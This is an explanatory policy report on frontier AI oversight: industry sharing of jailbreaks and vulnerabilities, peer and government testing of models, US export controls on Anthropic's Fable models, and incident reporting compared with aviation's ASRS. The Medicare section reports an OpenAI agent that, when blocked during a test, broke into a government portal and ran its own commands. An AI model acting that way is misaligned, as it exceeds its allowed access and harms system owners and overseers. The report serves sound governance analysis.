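### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Developers have a more regular channel for warnings in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit set up in 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and it needs a record of commitment to safety (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*).

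In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that works or a way to corrupt training data
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

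Only member firms receive the information. The Forum had already done some of this informally. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The agreement also limits how recipients can use a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A member can use a rival's finding to write an evaluation, repair its own systems or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not simply to build a better product. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. Its accounts of the agreement mention no penalty for a member that breaks the limits or keeps a finding to itself, which makes the Forum a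 coordinating body.

Outsiders can learn very little about how members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cyber security. The update gives no count of the warnings and describes no specific case. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but described none. Readers can't tell how often members exchange warnings or whether one company supplies most of them.

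Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak is dangerous to publish and a company that expects publicity will be slower to admit a weakness. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish the number of warnings in each category, how many members contributed and how long fixes usually took.

The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers first and is exploring how to share with governments. It distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies a public authority of a serious event. It argues that sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This argument makes sense for early warnings and near misses, but it would be a poor reason to excuse a company from reporting a serious accident that it had already described to competitors.

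Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on which security information companies may share under competition and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to a government agency might become public. He preferred to strengthen existing channels, including those between developers and the government, before building new ones.

### What the Forum recommends for outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) came out three weeks before the two companies published their results. It describes practices that member firms use or have considered, but does not set standards. It distinguishes three jobs that an outside assessor can do.

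An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether the evidence supports its conclusion about safety. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. If a developer reports that its model fell just short of being able to carry out AI research alone, for example, that test is worth repeating. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking scheme. Reviews of method are most useful early, while the developer can still change the test.

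An assessor can also test how robust the developer's conclusions are by using different methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. The Forum gives METR and Apollo Research as examples of organisations with their own methods. Alternatively, the assessor can supplement the developer's staff with scarce expertise, for instance in biological weapons. A model far from any danger threshold may need only targeted confirmation, while one near or over a threshold might also benefit from robustness testing.

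The Forum recommends that developers give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and that assessors show they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. It also describes outside testing as a complement to internal work and lets developers decide when to seek it and how deep it should go. This cautious position is in some tension with the Forum's own account of replication, which often requires a great deal of information.

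By this classification, OpenAI and Anthropic tested robustness. Each used its own methods to test the other's models and did not check the other's internal safety case. Confirmation would be harder between rivals, because the tester would have to see unpublished results, marking schemes and perhaps the reasoning behind a release decision. An independent assessor is better placed to do this, while a rival can contribute unfamiliar tests without seeing this material.

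### Musk's proposal for testing before release

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. His company SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, was not one of the Forum's six members in June, so the sharing agreement would not have covered it.

The models tested in 2025 were already on sale to the public, so the findings could only influence repairs and later versions. Testing before release could also lead the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. However, the tester would learn what a competitor was about to sell, and an alarming report could delay the launch. Unless someone else set the timetable, a slow test would also delay it, which would help the tester's own business.

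OpenAI and SpaceX have had trouble agreeing on ordinary commercial access. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that in August OpenAI moved to stop supplying models to a coding tool that SpaceX owns, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. In December the companies agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. The dispute was not about safety testing, but a tester of unreleased models would need more sensitive access than a customer does. Still, the companies reached a deal after years of feuding between Musk and Altman, which suggests that developers can agree on a contract despite considerable mistrust.

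### How far to trust a rival's test

The first argument for peer evaluation is that developers have the necessary skills. The Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that people who combine testing skill with knowledge of a particular danger are scarce. Rival developers already employ some of these people and have the computing power to run large tests. They also have a commercial reason to find faults that the model's own developer would rather not see, and their different methods may catch faults that the developer missed.

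A rival can also exaggerate a model's faults by publishing the worst of a thousand conversations, or by running the model in a set-up where it performs badly. An agreed protocol would do most to prevent this. Before testing starts, the two sides could fix the version of the model, its settings, the number of trials and what counts as a failure. The developer could supply its recommended software for tool use, which would probably have avoided many of the errors in Anthropic's tests. Graders should not know which company made the model, and someone independent should re-mark a sample. The tester should still choose the questions, so that it can try things the developer had not thought of.

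A protocol does less to prevent leniency. A tester can follow every agreed step and still put little effort into drawing out a dangerous ability, and effort is hard to specify in a contract. Two companies that test each other every year can become lenient without a secret deal, because each can see that a harsh report invites another in return. Leniency is riskier when both companies publish their findings. If a user or an independent evaluator later finds an obvious flaw, everyone can see which rival tested for it and found nothing. This only works if each company publishes its methods and negative results, with only the dangerous details removed.

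OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This is sensible because a developer can often spot mistakes in how others have used its model, but it also lets the developer press for milder wording. The tester could instead publish its original findings alongside the developer's reply, so that readers could see what changed.

A neutral host could prevent pairs of developers from trading favours directly by deciding who tests whom. It could arrange six developers in a ring, for example, with each testing the next, so that no two tested each other. This would not help if all six preferred mild reports, but the host could also secretly include models with planted flaws, which would expose testers that were not trying.

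Trade secrets can leak in both directions. The tester may collect thousands of answers from a competitor's model and could use them to train its own (distillation). If the tests run over the developer's API, the developer receives the questions and could train its next model to pass them. Publishing the results would not prevent either use. A protocol can forbid both and require each side to delete the data, much as the Forum's agreement limits what members can do with a warning, but violations would be hard to detect.

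A neutral host would help most here. It could run the tests on its own secure machines, keep the test questions hidden from the developer, and release only scores and selected transcripts to the tester. But the host would then have to protect several companies' most valuable models from theft. The tester would also see fewer transcripts, which matters because OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by reading large numbers of them.

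It is not obvious who should host the testing. The Forum already has the legal arrangements and its members' trust, but the members fund it and sit on its board, so although it is neutral between the companies, it is not independent of them. Apollo Research helped to arrange the 2025 exercise, but it also works for OpenAI. OpenAI suggested that the American and British government institutes could help to standardise test software. Nuclear operators also review one another, and an industry body organises their reviews. The planned standards authority for AI could take on a similar role.

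None of these safeguards deals well with faults that all the developers share. A company gains little by publicising a weakness that customers will recognise in its own product. Anthropic reported sycophancy in its own models as well as OpenAI's, but it was not obliged to and might have been less willing just before a major release. An evaluator with no model to sell would not have to decide whether to expose a flaw in its own product.

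## The international network of government AI institutes

Government institutes do not sell AI models. Since November 2024, the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union have worked together in an international network that sets no rules for developers. A year before the network began, a group of researchers proposed a more powerful body.

### The consortium proposed in 2023

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that outside testing lacked coordination. They listed six outside evaluators and thought only one, the RAND Corporation, had a strong record of objective research. The others had close ties to the companies whose models they tested, partly because the few people with the right skills tend to know each other.

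They expected developers to shop for lenient evaluators if governments required a pass but accepted one from any accredited evaluator. Evaluators could also duplicate each other's work while neglecting other dangers. For example, half might study deception while none studied whether AI concentrates political power. Evaluators had no common forum for reporting a faulty method or a dangerous capability. If someone found a dangerous capability, there was no procedure for deciding which developers should pause or restrict their models.

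The proposed consortium would have included developers and independent evaluators, and acted as an intermediary between them and governments. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large new system. If the planned computing power passed a threshold, the consortium would class the system as frontier and require repeated testing during training, including attempts to provoke unexpected behaviour. Systems below the threshold would face equally strict tests, but evaluators would not have to search continuously for new abilities.

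The consortium would also certify evaluators for particular risks and split the evaluation of each frontier system among several of them. Each evaluator would have to run its assigned tests and submit a report recommending approval or rejection. The consortium would fix the fee for each type of evaluation to prevent price competition, and could set fees high enough to attract specialists to neglected risks. The researchers left fundraising for the consortium itself until after consultation, workshops and a final proposal.

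This design would make evaluator shopping much harder, since developers would no longer choose who tested them. But it would make developers part of the body that assigned their evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested hiding the evaluators' identities from developers, but acknowledged that this might be unrealistic in such a small field. They also noted that fixed fees might need an exemption from American competition law.

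### What governments built

Governments began with bilateral agreements. The United States formally established its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and agreed in April to develop tests with its British counterpart. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised the American institute access to major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that neither company's agreement was legally binding.

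The network followed in November. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers and civil society groups attend some meetings, but only governments are members.

The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026 and leads the drafting of its guidance. Who leads the technical work depends on the project. In the latest joint test, Singapore led one half and the United Kingdom led the other. This spreads influence among the members and lets each contribute what it does best, although a small institute may have little to offer beyond its languages and staff time.

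In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its name earlier that year, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. CAISI has since become CAISSI. Governments that disagree about regulation can probably share a technical remit more easily, but it also takes the network further from the coordinated response to danger that Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted.

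### Three joint tests

The members ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The first two used conversational tasks, in which a model only has to answer a user, and showed that small changes in method could greatly alter the results. The third was the largest and tested AI agents that had to use software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names participants from every member except the United States.

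Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models as agents, using about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Only one model in each pair had downloadable weights. UK AISI withheld the names of all four.

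| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Adding new tasks and tools | France, Kenya |
| Checking Singapore's marking of the English data | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Translating the data and marking the results | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Trying other models, settings and judging instructions | France, South Korea |
| Adding further measures | Australia, France |

The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks, slightly more often than in the other languages overall, though in some categories they did no better in English, or did worse. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. The highest pass rates in an earlier conversational exercise were about 99 per cent. UK AISI treats this drop as a tentative sign that agents may be harder to make safe, but cautions that the exercises also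 used different models, topics and amounts of data.

The comparison between languages has a similar weakness. Different people translated the tasks and marked the answers in each language, so a low score in Korean, for example, could reflect the model, the translation or stricter marking. Translators also had to decide whether to translate the names of the tools. Several teams would have to mark the same transcripts to separate these causes.

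Automatic judges would remove some of this variation, but the two tested were not accurate enough. One disagreed with the human markers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all the first judge's disagreements were undeserved passes, a true pass rate of 40 per cent would appear as 63 per cent, an error as large as the gap between the two agents' best results.

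Britain led the cyber security work. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested agents built on two openly available models, using Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of hacking tasks. They agreed a baseline of ten attempts per task, each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). For the baseline, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. Each tester then varied some of these settings, or the agent's instructions and tools. Staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office read the transcripts to see why the agents had failed.

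Raising the temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Using the same setting for both models can therefore favour one of them, even when every institute follows the same procedure. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks and choosing the best for each model. This removes that advantage, but the score then depends partly on how well the evaluator tunes the settings.

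Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model tended to give up early, while the other kept going without achieving much. UK AISI cautions that a stronger model might make better use of the extra tokens, so an institute that copied the old limit could underestimate that model.

The models also encountered faults in the test software in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, although they could still have solved those tasks in other ways. Institutes that treat these failures differently can report different scores for the same performance. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks and meets a fault in 20 of its 50 failures, an institute that counts every task reports a score of 50 per cent, while one that excludes those 20 tasks reports 62.5 per cent.

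Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Either figure can be useful, but a reader who compares one institute's 10 per cent with another's 65 per cent will think the models are very different.

In the cyber work, the institutes tested only two models, tried few variations and had limited time, so their results are better evidence about methods than about AI agents in general. They also avoided the hardest practical problem, getting the developer's permission, because anyone can download the models they tested. But they showed that mutual recognition, under which one member would accept another's result without repeating the test, needs more than a shared set of questions. Members would also have to see each other's settings,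 marking rules and transcripts.

### What members agree on

In February 2026, UK AISI published the points the members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use. They should describe each test separately, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain the results are. They should also take account of different languages and cultures, and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them.

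These points cover how to test and report, but not how much ability is too much, which a government would need to know before refusing a release.

Members had not agreed whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm. The British institute's procedure starts that way, but a general benchmark may measure ability without reference to any particular harm. They had also not settled how flexible reporting templates should be, what evaluators should prioritise when money and staff are short, or which findings are too dangerous to share. Testing a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, raised further questions that testing the model alone does not.

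The members completed their first best-practice document at their July meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for outside evaluators. The document covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping records of each run. It includes advice on settings, scoring and debugging, the areas where the joint cyber test had problems.

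Some of the institutes also published their own answers to the February questions. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as working jailbreaks and data on biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to begin with a light test. Singapore's institute explained how to test complete systems in realistic conditions. The network plans to work next on guidance for testing agents.

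Outside evaluators may ignore this guidance, since the network does not license them. The guidance therefore has less force than the certification that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed.

| Problem identified in 2023 | Proposed consortium | Existing network |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can choose lenient evaluators | Certifies and assigns evaluators | Publishes guidance for evaluators |
| Evaluators duplicate work and neglect some risks | Assigns tests and sets fees | Divides tasks in joint exercises |
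| Evaluators have no forum for sharing methods | Sets common standards and circulates warnings | Holds workshops and publishes methods |
| Developers have no common response to danger | Coordinates pauses and other restrictions | Has no equivalent |

### No right to a model

The network can't block a release or compel a developer to submit a model. Its members depend on their own laws or on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early American agreements did not cover every frontier company or require the results to be public.

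Another government can also interfere with a member's access. The British institute lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that the American government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, then reversed the decision in October. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attributed the reversal to talks between the two governments and a recent summit with King Charles III. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country reliant on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

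Both countries belong to the network, but membership did not protect the British institute's access. The institute regained access through diplomacy, which a smaller member such as Kenya might find harder. A shared rule of the kind Vincent Ostrom described would have required each government to let the others test its companies' models, or at least explain why not.

Outsiders disagree about how far to go beyond the present arrangement. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes broadening the scientific work by connecting the institutes with the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, so that more countries can influence what the institutes measure. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report.az, 2026) reports that about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, consider voluntary commitments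 inadequate and have called for an international body to oversee the containment of models with advanced hacking abilities. Their proposal would require governments to agree on a new form of oversight.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The text published in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was already the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models and the order could have made it a gatekeeper.

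The main responsibility went to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for access. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

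Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

The voluntary approach had survived a dispute within the president's circle. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Trump postponed a nearly identical draft in May after pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both the draft and the signed order ruled out mandatory approval.

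The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss models if developers didn't take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if 30 days was too short. It also found the division of technical work between agencies unclear. CAISI could still do much of the testing, but security agencies control the process. The February agreement recommends repeating tests, but the network's other members can't easily repeat these because the process is classified.

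### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power. He signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. As written, it also covered the foreign staff of the network's other institutes.

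The letter required a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this was necessary to ensure compliance. The company had told customers that it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

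Lutnick cited two authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department enforces these rules through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is separate from NIST and CAISI.

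Mayer Brown questioned whether either authority reaches this far. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had distinguished using software remotely from exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the bureau control remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also described it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

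The technical grounds were also disputed. The press reported that an American company had told officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company examined what it believed was the method and found that it exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the American government, the British institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but even in the government's version, the weakness was found after two members' governments had tested the model.

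On 26 June Commerce exempted selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the system ad hoc. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

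Members of Congress had asked Commerce to explain its legal authority and its method of evaluation in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review of the controls had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore restrict a model without first consulting the government's own evaluation centre, which is also part of Commerce.

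### Are the institutes becoming gatekeepers?

In the United States, agencies other than the government's AI institute have become gatekeepers. The NSA classifies models and BIS has shown that it can restrict them, while the institute, CAISI, still has the formal role of testing. The order's ban on compulsory licensing did not prevent the June suspension, because the ban limits only what officials may do under one section of the order and does not affect export control law.

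Even the voluntary framework may be hard for a developer to refuse when a competitor has just lost access to its customers. On the day Commerce partly exempted Mythos, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step and said it hoped for a repeatable process.

The EU AI Office took part in the network's cyber tests and also has powers to enforce European law. Australia plans a regulator, while the British institute still depends on others for access. The members are therefore not following a single path towards enforcement powers, although more of them now work alongside a body that has such powers.

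There is a good argument for giving someone the power to block a release. If an institute found that a model could shut down hospitals, stopping its release would be better than only reporting the finding. Export controls let the US Commerce Department act quickly, whereas the network would have had to persuade the developer or a national authority. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

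The Fable case fell well short of such a process. Anthropic received the letter late on a Friday afternoon with no explanation of the technical concern, and one government's decision cut off users in every country from the model. A statute could define the danger that justifies a block, require an independent technical review and allow a rapid appeal. An institute could supply the evidence and leave the decision to another authority.

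That separation would also help protect the network's scientific work. Developers may share less with an institute if they expect its findings to trigger export controls, and institutes may share less with each other if a foreign government could use their results against a competitor. Members would need to agree in advance which findings they may pass to enforcement authorities, and which dangers are so serious that they must report them outside the network immediately.

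## Reporting incidents to a neutral body: aviation and frontier AI

Pilots and AI developers both have a reason to keep quiet about incidents if they expect to be punished for reporting them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Developers report some incidents to governments that can fine them, and decide for themselves whether to report the rest.

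### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, the investigation found that different parts of the aviation system were not sharing information. NASA (2021) describes the crash as the catalyst for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which it set up in April 1976 with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator.

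The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who has broken a rule has good reason not to tell the agency. The regulator's magazine, FAA Safety Briefing (2010), explains that NASA receives the reports as a non-regulatory third party to protect the identity of the people who file them. NASA also had researchers at its Ames centre who studied human error and could use the reports.

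### From a report to a warning

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews all file reports. They can report anything that might affect safety except accidents and crimes. In one report, a pilot who got lost among an airport's lights at night turned onto the wrong runway, then overshot the hold line for another by about ten feet. The pilot mentioned that the line had faded, a problem an airport can fix by repainting it.

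According to AOPA, at least two analysts read each report to identify the hazard. They flag any report in one of seven categories that need immediate action. NASA then removes the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them. It does this even for urgent warnings, so the FAA hears about the hazard promptly but does not learn who reported it. According to the FAA, NASA also removed the aircraft's make and model until 1995. That must have made it harder to spot faults specific to one type of aircraft.

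Warnings go to whichever authority or company might be able to fix the problem. One warning in 2007 was about a fault in a fire extinguisher bottle in the cargo hold of a regional jet. NASA sent between 154 and 342 warnings a year from 1999 to 2007, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. In a count of responses published by NASA (2008), recipients had acted because of the warning in 250 cases and disputed its facts in 140.

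Most reports never lead to a warning. By September 2017 NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 warnings, or about one for every 234 reports. It received over 106,000 reports in 2023. Researchers can still search the reports that led to no warning for recurring problems, although the public database holds only about 7 per cent of all reports, which the analysts choose.

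### What protection a pilot gets

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for any report that might reveal who was involved, and NASA promises not to release one. NASA says the system has never disclosed a reporter's identity.

If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, a pilot who has filed a report can still avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may record the violation. The pilot must prove that they filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it. They must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years. The FAA's circular on the programme limits this waiver of penalties to inadvertent violations.

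These conditions encourage prompt reports without excusing pilots who break rules repeatedly or on purpose. The system does not cover accidents, which go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crash investigator. NASA (2021) stresses that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of enforcement. ASRS can be lenient because other bodies hold people to account.

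### What the reports cannot show

ASRS reports describe what people believe they saw or did. The FAA cautions that nobody investigates them, except as part of the warning process, so their accuracy is unverified.

The reports also cannot show how often something happens. If 1,000 aircraft stray onto the wrong runway in one year and crews report 10 per cent of these errors, NASA receives 100 reports. If there are 800 errors the next year but, after a safety campaign, crews report 20 per cent of them, NASA receives 160 reports. Reports have risen by 60 per cent although errors have fallen by a fifth. Two crew members may also report the same event, and pilots who want the waiver have more reason to file than people who only witnessed a problem.

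A count of AI incidents would have the same weakness. If one developer reported twenty incidents and another reported two, the first might have more dangerous models, more users or better monitoring. Ranking developers by these counts would penalise them for monitoring more closely.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that gives researchers access to statistics. The site is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After the site blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages tabled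 in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
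| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy.

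He was angrier about the notice. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, describing a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled the email as one of those reports. The email said that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read files, but the address was a poor choice for telling a government that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

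ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the month between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since the company had been searching through billions of agent runs. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it while OpenAI investigated.

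A group of government agencies then carried out a Rapid Review. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendations most relevant to reporting. Recommendation 3 is to consider requiring incidents to be reported within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents involving agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by making it an offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

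### Where developers have to report

California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Australia announced a plan for its own law on the day it released the recommendations.

| | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Deadline |
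|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Any safety concern except an accident or crime (voluntary) | None, but ten days to qualify for the waiver |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| Australia, proposed | The Australian government | An "incident", not yet defined | "Rapidly", not yet defined |

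California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even without such harm, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

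California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year. This protects trade secrets, but unlike NASA's system, it does not hide the developer's identity from the government. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report.

The Australian plan would go further than either state law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties for frontier companies, including reporting incidents and allowing independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 but has not yet said which companies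 the law would cover or whether individual directors could be penalised.

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum also warn each other privately, and those that sell in the European Union must report to the EU AI Office.

### What a shared duty would have changed

OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident by 12 August. A 15-day deadline from that date would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have had to report by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did.

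But probably neither state's law would have applied, even if both had been in force and had covered incidents abroad, because nobody died or was injured and the agent got around the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. A shared duty to report would help in a case like this only if it covered unauthorised access to other people's computers, whether or not the access caused serious harm. Reports would also have to go to a recipient with staff on call who could recognise an important report and reach the affected agency within hours. The news took nine days to travel through the Australian government partly because there was no such recipient.

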